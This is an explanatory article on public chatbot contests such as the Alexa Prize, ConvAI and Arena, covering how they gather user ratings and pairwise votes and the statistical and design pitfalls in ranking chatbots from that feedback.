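# Open public chatbot competitions as a source of evaluation data: what they gather, how feedback is scored, and where the results mislead

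## What public chatbot contests are and which have supplied data

An open public chatbot contest is a competition or standing leaderboard (a published list of systems in order of score) in which members of the public talk with several chatbots, which are ranked by their feedback. Conference organisers and companies have run large contests since 2017. The early ones were prize competitions with a closing date. Arena, the best known today, is a commercial website that ranks AI models all year round. Every contest produces a set of conversations, many with a user's verdict attached, which researchers, AI companies and their customers treat as evidence about which system is better.

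The Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest among university teams, is a simple example of how a conversation becomes data. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked in the summer of 2017. Anyone with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" and hear a short message explaining that universities were building the chatbots and how to stop. Amazon's software then connected the user to one of 15 "socialbots" (chatbots for small talk), chosen at random. The bot introduced itself only as an Alexa Prize socialbot, so users rated it without knowing which team had built it. They talked for as long as they liked, said "stop", gave a score from one to five stars and could add a spoken comment. Amazon passed the score and comment to the team. Each conversation was in effect one row in a dataset, recording the bot, what each side said, the number of turns, the length in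 minutes and the star rating.

On Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals which models answered only after the vote, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*.

An Alexa user gives a *star rating*, a score for one conversation on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 5. An Arena visitor casts a *pairwise vote*, choosing between two answers or conversations shown side by side. Arena calls each such comparison a *battle*. A verdict is *blind* if the user gives it before learning which system produced the answer. The team or company that enters a chatbot is its *provider*.

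Besides verdicts, the host of a contest collects a *usage log*, an automatic record of each session. It covers the session's length, timing and language, any outside tools the chatbot called, and whether the person came back another day. An *annotated sample*, which takes more work, is a set of conversations or single replies that people or models label afterwards, for instance for coherence or errors. In 2017 Amazon's data analysts labelled hundreds of thousands of randomly selected exchanges, marking whether the bot's reply was correct, was interesting and fitted what came before.

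### What a contest adds to test sets and usage statistics

The usual way to compare AI systems is with a fixed test set, in which every system gets the same questions and a program scores the replies against stored answers. This method is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it, but it works badly for open conversation, where the stored answer is only one of many good ones. *Alexa Prize* (Khatri, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who asks what the bot thinks of Barack Obama, a question with thousands of reasonable replies.

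The second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2), held in 2018, put entrants through a fixed test and then conversations with people, so the two sets of results can be compared. One automatic measure was the F1 score, which combines the proportion of the reply's words that occur in the stored answer with the proportion of the stored answer's words that occur in the reply. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, report that a program which always answered "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, while the best entrant scored 19.5. The organisers had built this sentence from frequent words in the training data, and a person talking to the program would have noticed the nonsense within a turn or two. The Hugging Face team won the automatic round by a wide margin, but the grand prize, which depended on human evaluation,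 went to Lost in Conversation, which had placed sixth in the automatic round.

In a public chatbot contest, people judge the responses, but there is no fixed set of questions. Users choose their own topics, so nobody can prepare answers in advance, and two systems receive the same request only if the host sends it to both.

A company's statistics about its own users may cover far more people than any contest, but those people chose the product and know its name, and the company has no record of how they would have got on with a rival. High usage or a high average rating therefore doesn't show that the product would win a comparison. A contest host can send similar users to competing systems and withhold the systems' names, which makes the users' judgments comparable, unlike separate companies' figures.

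### From prize competitions to a standing leaderboard

The Loebner Prize, which Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, was a small forerunner of these contests. It followed the format of the Turing test, in which a judge typed messages to a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. The prize went to the program that the judges found most human-like. It relied on a few judges rather than a large public. Amazon chose not to use this format for the Alexa Prize, where users knew they were talking to a machine and were meant to have a good conversation with it.

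ConvAI began in 2017 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Volunteers discussed short Wikipedia passages with the competing bots and scored the quality of the dialogue. The best bot scored 2.746, compared with 3.8 for human partners. Some volunteers found the passages dull, so in 2018 the organisers switched to small talk between strangers. Each side received an invented persona of a few sentences ("I like to ski", "I recently got a cat") and tried to get to know the other. Teams had to submit their code, which let the organisers run the bots without the teams' influence.

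ConvAI2 tested the leading entries on paid workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and on unpaid volunteers using the messaging services Facebook Messenger and Telegram. The organisers discounted the volunteers' results because many of those conversations were senseless or offensive, or did not follow the instructions. The paid workers therefore decided the grand prize, so ConvAI2 is only partly a public contest.

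The Alexa Prize had far more traffic because Amazon could offer the socialbots to millions of existing Alexa customers. Amazon announced the $2.5 million competition in September 2016. The goal, which it expected to take years to reach, was a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Amazon selected 18 teams, of which 15 went live in May 2017. Public ratings strongly influenced the competition but did not decide the winner. According to Khatri and colleagues, average user ratings alone determined two of the finalists. Amazon chose another based on the judgements of more than a thousand employee volunteers and measurements of the conversations. The finalists then competed before three judges in November.

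Amazon ran five of these socialbot challenges. The last result dates from September 2023, when the University of California, Santa Barbara came first among nine teams, according to *UCSB and Stanford Win Top Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 Awards* (2023). By then, a socialbot had to score 4.0 from a panel of judges and, in the judges' view, stay coherent and engaging for 20 minutes in at least two-thirds of its conversations with them. Amazon reported that no team met this target.

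The socialbot series appears to have ended there. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* still describe the fifth challenge, and the company's university competition has moved to another subject. The next one, the Nova AI Challenge, took applications until September 2024 and dealt with language models that write secure code. The Czech Technical University in Prague, which says it entered every earlier edition, regards it as the former Alexa Prize under a new name (CTU, 2025). But the competition no longer gathers the judgments of ordinary users. Under Amazon's rules for 2026, programs that simulate well-meaning and malicious users talk to the coding assistants, and a mixture of automated tests and human evaluation produces the ranking.

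Chai Research runs a companion app where people chat with invented characters. It has held contests in which language models submitted by outside developers are ranked by how the app's users react to them.

Chatbot Arena had no closing date. It began in early 2023 as a project of the Sky Computing Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. Its entrants were language models that companies and research groups were already releasing, rather than student projects built for the contest, and the ranking changed as new models arrived and new votes came in. For its first year and a half, the site belonged to LMSYS, a research collective with several other projects. It moved to its own web address in September 2024. *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (LMSys, 2024) gives independence and long-term growth as the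 reasons.

In spring 2025 the project became a company called LMArena, and in September it began to sell evaluations to businesses, including the model developers it ranks. In January 2026 it raised $150 million from investors and shortened its name to Arena. Arena announced that by June its evaluation business was earning at a rate of $100 million a year. The site now has separate leaderboards for text, web development, search, documents, images, video and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps).

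Yupp, a rival, let people compare answers from about 800 models for free and planned to sell the resulting evaluations to AI laboratories. It signed up more than 1.3 million users and found some paying customers, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M* quotes the founders as saying they had not reached "a strong enough product-market fit". They attributed this partly to how fast the models had improved.

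The main contests differ in size by several orders of magnitude:

| Contest | Held | Entrants | People taking part | Data gathered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI | 2017 | 10 systems | over 1,500 volunteers | over 4,000 dialogues | Dinan and colleagues |
| ConvAI2 | 2018 | 23 teams, 6 of them in the human round | paid workers and volunteers | about 5,000 long dialogues together with ConvAI | Dinan and colleagues; *Conversational Intelligence Challenge* |
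| Alexa Prize, first challenge | May to November 2017 | 15 socialbots | Alexa customers | over 40,000 hours of conversation | Ram and colleagues |
| Arena | since 2023 | over 400 public models by April 2025 | over 10 million a month by June 2026 | over 700 million conversations and 82 million votes by June 2026 | Arena |

The figures in the data column are in different units that cannot be converted into one another. Amazon counted hours and "millions of interactions", and an interaction can be a single exchange within a conversation. Arena recorded roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, and the votes are the relevant number for a ranking. Visitors can also pick a model by name and use it, so a good part of the 700 million conversations may not have been battles.

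Most of Arena's votes are also recent. The site had a little over 3 million in April 2025, after two years, and 82 million fourteen months later. Around 95 per cent of the votes came after the project announced it would become a company, and a study of the early votes describes a much smaller site.

### Who uses the data

ConvAI gave researchers the most complete access, since its organisers published both the dialogues and the winning systems. *Conversational Intelligence Challenge*, an overview of both rounds, suggests using the dialogues to train programs that evaluate conversations automatically, or to improve the chatbots. Amazon gave competing teams a lot of material but did not release the Alexa Prize data openly. Arena publishes samples; in January 2026, LMArena counted 145,000 openly available battle records, compared with 50 million votes since the previous May, or about three records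 per thousand votes.

Competitors have trained their bots on users' ratings from the start. Most Alexa Prize bots generated several candidate replies and picked one. The University of Montreal's team used the ratings to train the component that chose the reply, through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its choices to earn a higher reward. Amazon also added what people said to the socialbots to the training data of its speech recogniser, whose word error rate on conversational tests fell by nearly 40 per cent over the competition.

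Companies that buy AI services want to know which model will serve them best, and model developers want to know where their models fall short. LMArena named both groups as customers when it raised money in January 2026. A good ranking is also publicity. A member of the Santa Barbara team said they were "most proud" of a system that had held first place on the user-rating leaderboard. When LMArena invited visitors to try a new Google image model in August 2025, its headline used "Nano Banana", the model's code name during testing on the site.

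Ratings and conversation lengths can rise without a chatbot getting better at conversation. This happened in the first Alexa Prize, when several teams added games and quizzes to their socialbots. Both measures rose significantly among some groups of users, and Amazon barred the games from the final round.

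## Matching users with chatbots and asking for a verdict

Amazon influenced the ratings in its own contest through many decisions, including its ban on games. A contest's organizer also decides how to invite users, which chatbot each user talks to, what to tell users beforehand, and when to ask for a verdict and how to word the question.

The way a competition recruits users affects who takes part. According to Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Amazon opened that contest to its own employees in October 2019 and to all US Alexa customers five weeks later, and advertised it in customer emails, on social media and on blogs. ConvAI had no customers to draw on, so it appealed to people who cared about the research. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, invited readers of its *NIPS Conversational Intelligence Challenge Call for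 Human Evaluators* to help "make next generation chatbots truly intelligent". IVADO (2017), a research consortium in the same city, reported that members of the competing teams were to judge the bots alongside the volunteers. This is risky, because developers may recognise a bot by its style and have a stake in the outcome. Arena is open to anyone who visits its website.

### Random assignment and hidden names

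If users choose which chatbot to rate, the scores partly measure fame. Suppose a thousand people visit a website that offers two equally good chatbots, one from a famous company and one from an unknown team. Half the visitors are easily pleased and give any chatbot 4 stars, while the other half are hard to please and give any chatbot 2. Most of the easily pleased visitors choose the name they recognize, so 400 rate the famous chatbot and 100 the unknown one. The hard-to-please visitors prefer to try something obscure, so 100 rate the famous chatbot and 400 the unknown one. The famous chatbot then averages (400 × 4 + 100 × 2) / 500 = 3.6 stars, and the unknown one 2.4. The whole gap of 1.2 stars comes from which visitors chose which chatbot, and adding more visitors who behaved the same way would not reduce it.

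If the website assigns the chatbots at random, each gets about 250 people of each kind and both average about 3.0. But if half of the famous chatbot's users add a star because they recognize its name and expect it to be good, its average rises to 3.5. Random assignment can't prevent this, so the website also has to hide the name.

Amazon was still connecting users to random socialbots in 2021, according to *Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge Year IV* (2021). It also required the teams to stay anonymous in conversations, because a bot that introduced itself as Stanford's would have told users whose bot they were judging. Arena draws new anonymous models after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, according to its *FAQ*. Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them side by side, but Arena leaves those votes out of its ranking, along with any vote cast in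 an anonymous battle after the models' names are revealed.

Random assignment matters more in the Alexa Prize than on Arena. An Arena visitor judges two models at once, so a person who is hard to please is hard on both. Most Alexa users talked to only one socialbot. *Let's Chat* (Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues, 2022) reports 1.1 conversations per user across 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 finalists. Comparing two socialbots therefore mostly means comparing two groups of people, which is fair only if the groups are large and users are assigned at random.

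The organisers of the first ConvAI did not tell volunteers whether their partner was a chatbot. *The RLLChatbot* (Gontier, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), which describes one of the entries, reports that volunteers might be paired with another volunteer. This gave the organisers human scores to compare with the bots', but it used up many volunteers: of the 2,778 conversations in the first round, only 441 involved a bot. Data remained scarce in the final. *NIPS Conversational Intelligence Challenge 2017 Winner System* (Yusupov and Kuratov, 2018) lists 68 dialogues for the winning bot it describes, 53 for poetwannabe, which it calls the other winning system, and only 13 for the RLLChatbot, which had the third-highest score. Organisers therefore need to check how many conversations each bot gets, as well as whether the matching is random.

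Changes to the instructions are less of a problem if they apply to every competitor at the same time. Amazon changed its introductory message during the third Alexa Prize to suit the phase of the contest. Users in any given week heard the same message whichever socialbot they got, so that week's ranking was still fair. A rise in the average rating from one phase to the next is harder to interpret, because both the socialbots and the message had changed.

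### What each question measures

When an Alexa user ended the conversation, Alexa asked, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" and requested a rating of one to five stars. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) gives this wording for the first contest, and Amazon kept it for the third. The rating measures how much users want to return, which suits a product meant for company. It also comes from the person who had the conversation, whereas earlier researchers had mostly shown transcripts to outsiders.

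The reason for the rating is unknown. Two stars may mean that the bot misheard the user, got a fact wrong or kept talking about sport. Some people may enjoy a conversation but not want another. In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) object to the five-point scale because each user applies criteria that nobody else can see.

The wording of a question can affect the scores users give. Amazon recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to rate their conversations for engagement, meaning how interesting they were. They gave more than 10,000 conversations an average score of 2.4, compared with 3 from all Alexa users. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that people score more harshly when they judge a socialbot on one quality. That is plausible, but the recruits were also different people from the ordinary users, who had simply said "let's chat". To isolate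 the effect of the wording, Amazon would have had to assign the question at random too.

In 2017, ConvAI users could vote each of their partner's messages up or down while discussing a Wikipedia passage. At the end they scored the whole dialogue from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good") for quality, breadth and engagement. In 2018, when each side had a persona, the paid workers rated the whole conversation by answering one question, "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", on a scale from 1 to 4. They also had to say which of two personas their partner had been using.

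A vote on a message measures the quality of one reply in its context and is therefore useful for finding faults and for training. Gontier and colleagues extracted 8,902 voted messages from the first-round data and used them to train the part of their bot that chose between possible replies. But voting was optional, and users voted on only about 15 per cent of the bots' messages, so the voted messages may well have been the ones that stood out.

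Message votes can also miss faults that develop over a whole conversation. The ConvAI2 organisers wanted to know why the paid workers had preferred Lost in Conversation to the Hugging Face bot, so two annotators reread a random sample of both bots' conversations without knowing which was which. A common complaint was that the Hugging Face bot asked too many questions. The logs confirmed this. In 100 conversations, the bot began a reply with a question word such as "what" or "where" 107 times, compared with 12 for human partners. Many of these questions would have been good replies on their own, but users get tired of them after several in a row.

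The annotators also scored the conversations, and they were stricter than the paid workers:

| Who scored the sample (1 to 4) | Hugging Face | Lost in Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 2.80 | 3.29 |
| First annotator | 2.47 | 2.78 |
| Second annotator | 2.00 | 2.71 |

The same bot ranks first in all three rows, but the second annotator scored the better bot lower than the paid workers scored the worse one. Scores from different raters therefore can't go into one table as if they were on the same scale.

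A score for the whole conversation, unlike a vote on each message, doesn't show where things went wrong. It is also easy to give without thinking. Dinan and colleagues reproduce a volunteer's chat that consists almost entirely of the word "Bye" but got 5 out of 5, while a sensible conversation about dogs and ice hockey got 4.

The persona question had a clear right answer, but it was not a good measure of conversation. People identified the ADAPT Centre bot's persona 93 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they did with human partners, yet they enjoyed talking to it least, giving it an average enjoyment score of 1.6. The organisers often saw bots repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes the persona easy to recognise but also makes the conversation dull.

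On Arena, visitors judge answers rather than a conversation partner, and vote with one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. A vote for A or B shows which answer the person preferred for that request, but not how good either was, since two poor answers can lead to the same vote as two excellent ones. It also counts the same whether the preferred answer was slightly better or the only usable one. The "both bad" button lets visitors report that both answers were poor, but there is no "both excellent" button, so a tie could mean that both were excellent or merely adequate. Because the models change after each vote, Arena's battles provide little evidence on the question Amazon asked, whether the person would want to come back to the same chatbot.

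### Ratings or comparisons

An organiser might hope that a direct comparison would be less sensitive to who is judging. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, found the reverse. They used 400 conversations of 30 turns each between people and four chatbots, and collected judgements from four groups:

- 46 students who had held the conversations themselves
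- 8 other students, who only read them
- 32 crowdworkers from an annotation company, who also only read them
- 3 chatbot developers, who had not worked on any of the four bots and also only read them

Each group rated conversations from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance, consistency and overall quality. It also compared conversations in pairs and chose the better one on each quality.

The groups agreed poorly on individual conversations under both methods. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For overall quality, alpha between any two groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.51 with ratings and from 0.16 to 0.40 with choices. A single user's verdict on a single conversation is therefore weak evidence, whether the organiser asks for a rating or a choice.

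A contest is meant to compare chatbots, though, and for that the groups need not agree on every conversation. If one group gives two bots 3.0 and 3.5 while another gives them 4.0 and 4.5, the groups disagree about the level but see the same gap. Finch and colleagues therefore calculated an effect size E for each pair of bots, which for ratings is the difference between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. They then measured how far two groups A and B differed, averaging over all N pairs of bots:

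(1/N) × Σ |E_A(bot 1, bot 2) − E_B(bot 1, bot 2)|

A result of 0 would mean that both groups saw the same gaps between bots. Between groups other than developers, the difference was small with ratings, rarely exceeding 0.2. It was generally larger with choices. Developers stood out under both methods, and their results often differed from another group's by more than 0.4. Yet they had agreed most with other groups on individual conversations. The researchers attribute this to developers giving more extreme verdicts when they did disagree, which made the gaps between bots look bigger. They recommend ratings, and advise against using developers to find out what ordinary people think. By that advice, ConvAI should not have let the teams judge.

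How much this counts against Arena is less clear. The study covers only four bots, and the developers compared 72 pairs of conversations. With so few, chance alone will make the groups look different. The effect size for choices also uses a different formula, based on how often each bot won, so the two sets of differences are not strictly on the same scale. More importantly, the evaluators compared two separate 30-turn conversations, which may have been about quite different things. An Arena visitor compares two answers to the same request, which is easier to do consistently.

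Five user studies at Amazon also provide direct evidence that ratings lose information. People talked to three socialbots and rated each from 1 to 5. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, they often gave several bots the same score even though they had a clear order of preference among them. A five-point scale can't record a preference smaller than one point, and this problem gets worse as the competitors get closer in quality. Comparisons have another advantage in a contest that runs for years. If users come to expect more from every chatbot, ratings fall for all of them, but a choice between two current models is less affected.

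Ratings are probably the better choice if the organiser wants to know whether a chatbot is good enough, or expects the mix of users to change. Comparisons are better for separating strong competitors that the same person can try side by side. The organiser can also ask for both. The 46 students rated each bot straight after talking to it and chose between their two bots at the end of the session. Asking for both makes the session longer, and a member of the public can leave at any time.

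### Giving people a task, or none

Most contests for general conversation have told users little more than to start talking. Doğruöz and Skantze examined what people do with that freedom, using conversations from Google's evaluation of its chatbot Meena. Crowdworkers in that evaluation had to chat for 14 to 28 turns and got no instructions about the subject. Two annotators sorted the first 50 conversations using a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation, including gossip, complaining, making plans and breaking bad news, that earlier researchers had drawn up from students' diaries. Both annotators classed 44 of the 50 as small talk.

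Google had also paired crowdworkers with each other under mostly the same instructions, and 49 of those 50 conversations were small talk, so Meena's limitations were not the reason. Strangers with no purpose for their conversation have little else to talk about. A contest set up this way measures skill at small talk, even if its organisers call the result a ranking of "open-domain" chatbots.

The researchers then gave the conversations a purpose. One tester held 16 kinds of conversation with Facebook's chatbot Blender and the same 16 with a human stranger, and five judges compared each pair of transcripts. The judges preferred the human in 15 of the 16 kinds and had no preference in the other, persuasion. In an earlier evaluation, based on the aimless chats collected for Meena, judges had preferred the best version of Blender to a human in 49 per cent of comparisons.

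This was a small pilot with a smaller version of Blender, and the human also won at small talk, so the change of task can't fully explain the difference. The tester's behaviour may matter just as much. In the tester's conversations, Blender competed against a cooperative human, and the tester had instructions to keep to the purpose even when the bot's replies made no sense. A crowdworker with no purpose can change the subject, which hides the bot's failure to follow the conversation.

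Giving users something to talk about, as ConvAI did, only partly solves the problem, because they may not care about the material. Yusupov and Kuratov made their bot able to summarise the passage partly because they expected some users wouldn't read it. A persona gives users a few things to say but, as Doğruöz and Skantze point out, no reason for the conversation.

Some users have purposes that differ from the organiser's. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab noted that chatbots that do well with crowdworkers under controlled conditions face a much wider range of expectations in the Alexa Prize. In the 2021 conversations that Soper and colleagues studied, 65 per cent of users' queries were social, such as asking for the bot's opinion, and 35 per cent were functional, such as asking for a fact or asking the bot to sing. In 38.9 per cent of conversations, the user at some point reverted to the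 command "Alexa", as if talking to the ordinary voice assistant, often after an unsatisfactory reply. The users' median turn was three words long, and the bot's was 21.

Functional queries were associated with higher ratings than social ones. Soper and colleagues offer three possible explanations: people may prefer to use a computer for practical things, this bot may have handled functional queries better, or users may have brought expectations from other bots. Whatever the reason, a team might raise its ratings by steering users towards factual questions. Random assignment gives every bot a similar mix of users, but it doesn't control what the bot encourages them to talk about.

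Arena avoids part of this problem because both models receive the visitor's request and neither can choose an easier one. It doesn't set a task either, so the ranking reflects whatever visitors type. To learn which model handles insurance claims best, a company would have to recruit people with claims to settle, or at least find the battles in which visitors asked about claims.

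## Turning star ratings into a score

At the end of a contest round, each chatbot's score is usually the mean of its star ratings. The mean can mislead because the people who rated may have been unusually generous by chance, or because they may differ systematically from those who didn't rate. More ratings will correct only the chance error.

### The mean and its margin of error

Suppose a chatbot has 1,500 conversations in a week and 600 of them end with a rating. The ratings average 3.5, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around their mean) of 1.4. That figure is realistic: Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues report 1.5 for all the competitors in the first Alexa Prize in the 2017 version of their paper, *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*. A standard deviation of 1.4 is large for a five-point scale, where the maximum is about 2, reached when half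 the users give 1 star and half give 5.

Another 600 users would have produced a slightly different mean. The standard error estimates how large such differences typically are:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of ratings) = 1.4 / √600 ≈ 0.06

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean, here from 3.39 to 3.61. This is the range of scores compatible with the ratings if chance is the only source of error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, halving it takes four times as many ratings.

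Suppose a rival averages 3.6, with the same number of ratings and the same spread. Because both means are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(0.057² + 0.057²) ≈ 0.08, which is larger than either mean's own. The 95 per cent interval for the rival's lead runs from −0.06 to 0.26. This includes zero, so the rival is not clearly better. If the true gap were 0.1, the organiser would need about 3,100 ratings of each chatbot for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

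The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, so 20 ratings from one enthusiast are weaker evidence than 20 from different people. It also assumes that the organiser recorded the ratings correctly, which can be difficult when users speak them. In 2017 Amazon planned to collect whole numbers, but many users gave ratings like "three and a half", so it added support for fractions. For the semifinals, it also had people transcribe every spoken rating to check it, according to Ram and colleagues.

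The number of ratings each chatbot receives depends on how the organiser divides the traffic. Early in the 2017 contest, Amazon sent more users to the socialbots with higher ratings. This gave users better conversations on average, but the lower-rated bots received fewer ratings and so had larger standard errors. In the semifinals, when ratings decided which bots advanced, Amazon sent equal traffic to each.

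### Conversations without a rating

In the example, 900 of the 1,500 conversations ended without a rating. If all 900 users would have given 1 star, the mean over everyone would be (600 × 3.5 + 900 × 1) / 1,500 = 2.0. If they would all have given 5 stars, it would be 4.4. This range is 2.4 stars wide, compared with 0.2 for the confidence interval. More traffic does not narrow the range. With 1.5 million conversations and 600,000 ratings, the standard error would fall to 0.002, but the bounds would still be 2.0 and 4.4. On a scale from 1 to 5, the width of the range is always four times the proportion of conversations without a rating.

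Those extremes are implausible, but a small difference among the users who didn't rate can reverse a close comparison. The rival's lead of 0.1 stars among the 40 per cent who rated amounts to only 0.04 across all users, so it disappears if the rival's non-raters would have given 0.07 stars less than the first chatbot's. Random assignment gives both chatbots the same kind of users at the start, but it doesn't make those users equally likely to stay for the question at the end. If one chatbot annoys people so much that they leave early, its score omits what would have been its worst ratings.

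The Alexa Prize lost ratings on about this scale. Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, studied the 2017 conversations of Alana, a finalist from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. They write that users rated fewer than 50 per cent of conversations, though their own counts, over 100,000 rated out of more than 200,000, put the share at about half. Some of the unrated conversations probably had no user opinion to record, because conversations of fewer than three turns were often started by accident. An organiser can decide before the contest which conversations count, then publish the proportion of those that were rated for each chatbot. A large difference between two chatbots' proportions would be a warning that their ratings may not be comparable.

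There is some evidence about who skips the question. Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, in *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, added a story to an experimental Amazon chatbot that talks about subjects such as films, news and pets. The chatbot offered the story to 760 users, of whom 307, or 40 per cent, went on to rate the conversation. Users who accepted the story rated more often than those who declined it, and they gave higher ratings:

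| | Accepted the story | Declined the story |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 532 | 228 |
| Gave a rating | 233 (44%) | 74 (32%) |
| Average rating | 3.63 | 3.0 |

The more satisfied group is overrepresented among the ratings, so the plain mean of about 3.48 is too high. Weighting each group by its share of all 760 users lowers it to 3.44. This small correction assumes that the silent users in each group have the same opinions as those who rated, which we can't confirm from the ratings. Without that assumption, the mean for this chatbot could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.4, the same range as in the constructed example.

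The story also contained questions about the listener's personality, such as whether they would have checked on a stranger who looked sad. More agreeable users gave higher ratings, although agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5 per cent of the variation. The listeners who left a rating were mostly agreeable, and the researchers suspect such people are more willing to hear a story and answer the question. They can't test this directly, because users who declined the story never got the personality questions.

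If agreeable people are more likely to leave a rating, whichever chatbot they used, all the averages are too high by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same. A comparison is misleading when the missing ratings differ between chatbots.

### How much one rating reveals

Even when users leave a rating, it is a poor guide to how the conversation went. Conversations in the 2017 contest averaged about two and a half minutes, and roughly a tenth lasted more than ten minutes, but each got at most one score. Shalyminov and colleagues found that some users gave good ratings to clearly bad dialogues, and vice versa.

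They compared the ratings with two other signs of a good conversation, its length and users' remarks during it, such as "that's pretty cool". A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with length, 0.11 with the number of turns containing positive feedback and 0.04 with the number containing negative feedback. Length therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

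Length had a much higher correlation with positive feedback, 0.67, which the researchers took as a sign that length might be the better measure of satisfaction. This is less convincing than it looks, because a longer conversation has more turns in which users can give feedback of either kind, and length also had a correlation of 0.49 with negative feedback.

The low figures may also hide a nonlinear relationship. *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, the Stanford team's account of its 2020 socialbot Chirpy Cardinal, reports that ratings rose with the number of turns and then fell. The paper suggests that the bot had limited material and that users grew dissatisfied once the novelty wore off.

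If a rating depends so much on the user, another person judging the same conversation should often disagree. Cervone, Gambi and colleagues tested this in *Automatically Predicting User Ratings for Conversational Systems*, using conversations with Roving Mind, the University of Trento's 2017 entry. Two members of the team rated 100 of these conversations, chosen at random. Their scores correlated at 0.71 with each other, but only at 0.54 and 0.40 with the users' scores. The team members mostly used the middle of the scale, while users gave more 1s and 5s.

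The study shows that an organiser can't assume a careful judge would give a conversation the same rating as the user did. Even the two experts agreed only partly with each other. The users weren't necessarily wrong, though. The experts came from the same team and knew the bot, so they probably shared ideas about what it should do, whereas the user had the conversation and knew whether it was enjoyable.

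Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films between users and Gunrock, the winner of the 2018 Alexa Prize. Users gave 5 stars to 44 per cent of the conversations. The mean rating was 3.74, with a standard deviation of 1.39. An expert who reread 50 of the five-star conversations gave 27 of them 4 or less.

The researchers then showed experts about 400 pairs of these conversations and asked after which one a user would be more likely to come back. Two experts agreed well on the answers, with a kappa of 0.83 (a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). But they often preferred the conversation that had the lower star rating:

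| Difference between the two users' ratings | Pairs in which experts disagreed with the ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

A one-star difference between two users' ratings predicts which conversation the experts would prefer little better than a coin toss, which would disagree with them 50 per cent of the time. A four-star difference is informative, but the experts still prefer the lower-rated conversation in about one pair in six. The conversations all came from a single bot, and those in each pair were alike in topic and length, which makes them unusually hard to tell apart. Comparing a conversation with a good bot to one with a bad bot should be easier.

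### Averaging over many conversations

Much of this noise averages out over thousands of conversations when users are assigned to chatbots at random. Some users are in a bad mood, some give everything 5 stars, and some expected a search engine, but each chatbot gets a similar mix of them, so the remaining differences in average rating mostly reflect differences between the chatbots.

The Alexa Prize data fit this explanation. In single conversations with Alana, length and rating were almost unrelated. But when Venkatesh and colleagues compared whole socialbots, each bot's median conversation length had a correlation of 0.81 with its average rating. Bots that gave wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate replies more often had lower average ratings, with a correlation of −0.88. Gabriel and colleagues report that, over several years of the contest, individual ratings were hard to predict, but bots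 with longer conversations and more engaging replies tended to have higher averages.

The 2017 correlations come from about 15 bots that differed a lot in quality. The best bots are harder to tell apart. In one week after the 2020 competition period, the five finalists' averages lay between 3.56 and 3.73, so bots next to each other in the ranking were about 0.04 stars apart on average. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the organiser would need about 9,400 ratings of each bot for the confidence interval around a measured gap of 0.04 to exclude zero.

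Amazon could collect enough ratings to estimate a chatbot's weekly mean precisely. Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis* (2018) reports more than 1.7 million conversations with that year's three finalists over 18 weeks. If the conversations were split equally, each finalist had about 31,000 a week. Even if only 40 per cent of users left a rating, the standard error of a weekly mean would be about 0.01 stars.

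At that size, sampling error is no longer the main concern. The typical total error of a mean is

√(bias² + standard deviation² / number of ratings)

Only the second term shrinks as ratings come in. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error falls to 0.1 stars after 196 ratings. Beyond that point, a bias of 0.1 stars is larger than the standard error. A large contest can therefore report a score to two decimal places, with a narrow confidence interval, even though the first decimal place is wrong.

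### Counting only frequent users

Amazon also calculated an average for frequent users, meaning people who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice. The idea was that people who have had several conversations know what to expect and can compare bots, whereas a newcomer may be rating the novelty of talking to a machine.

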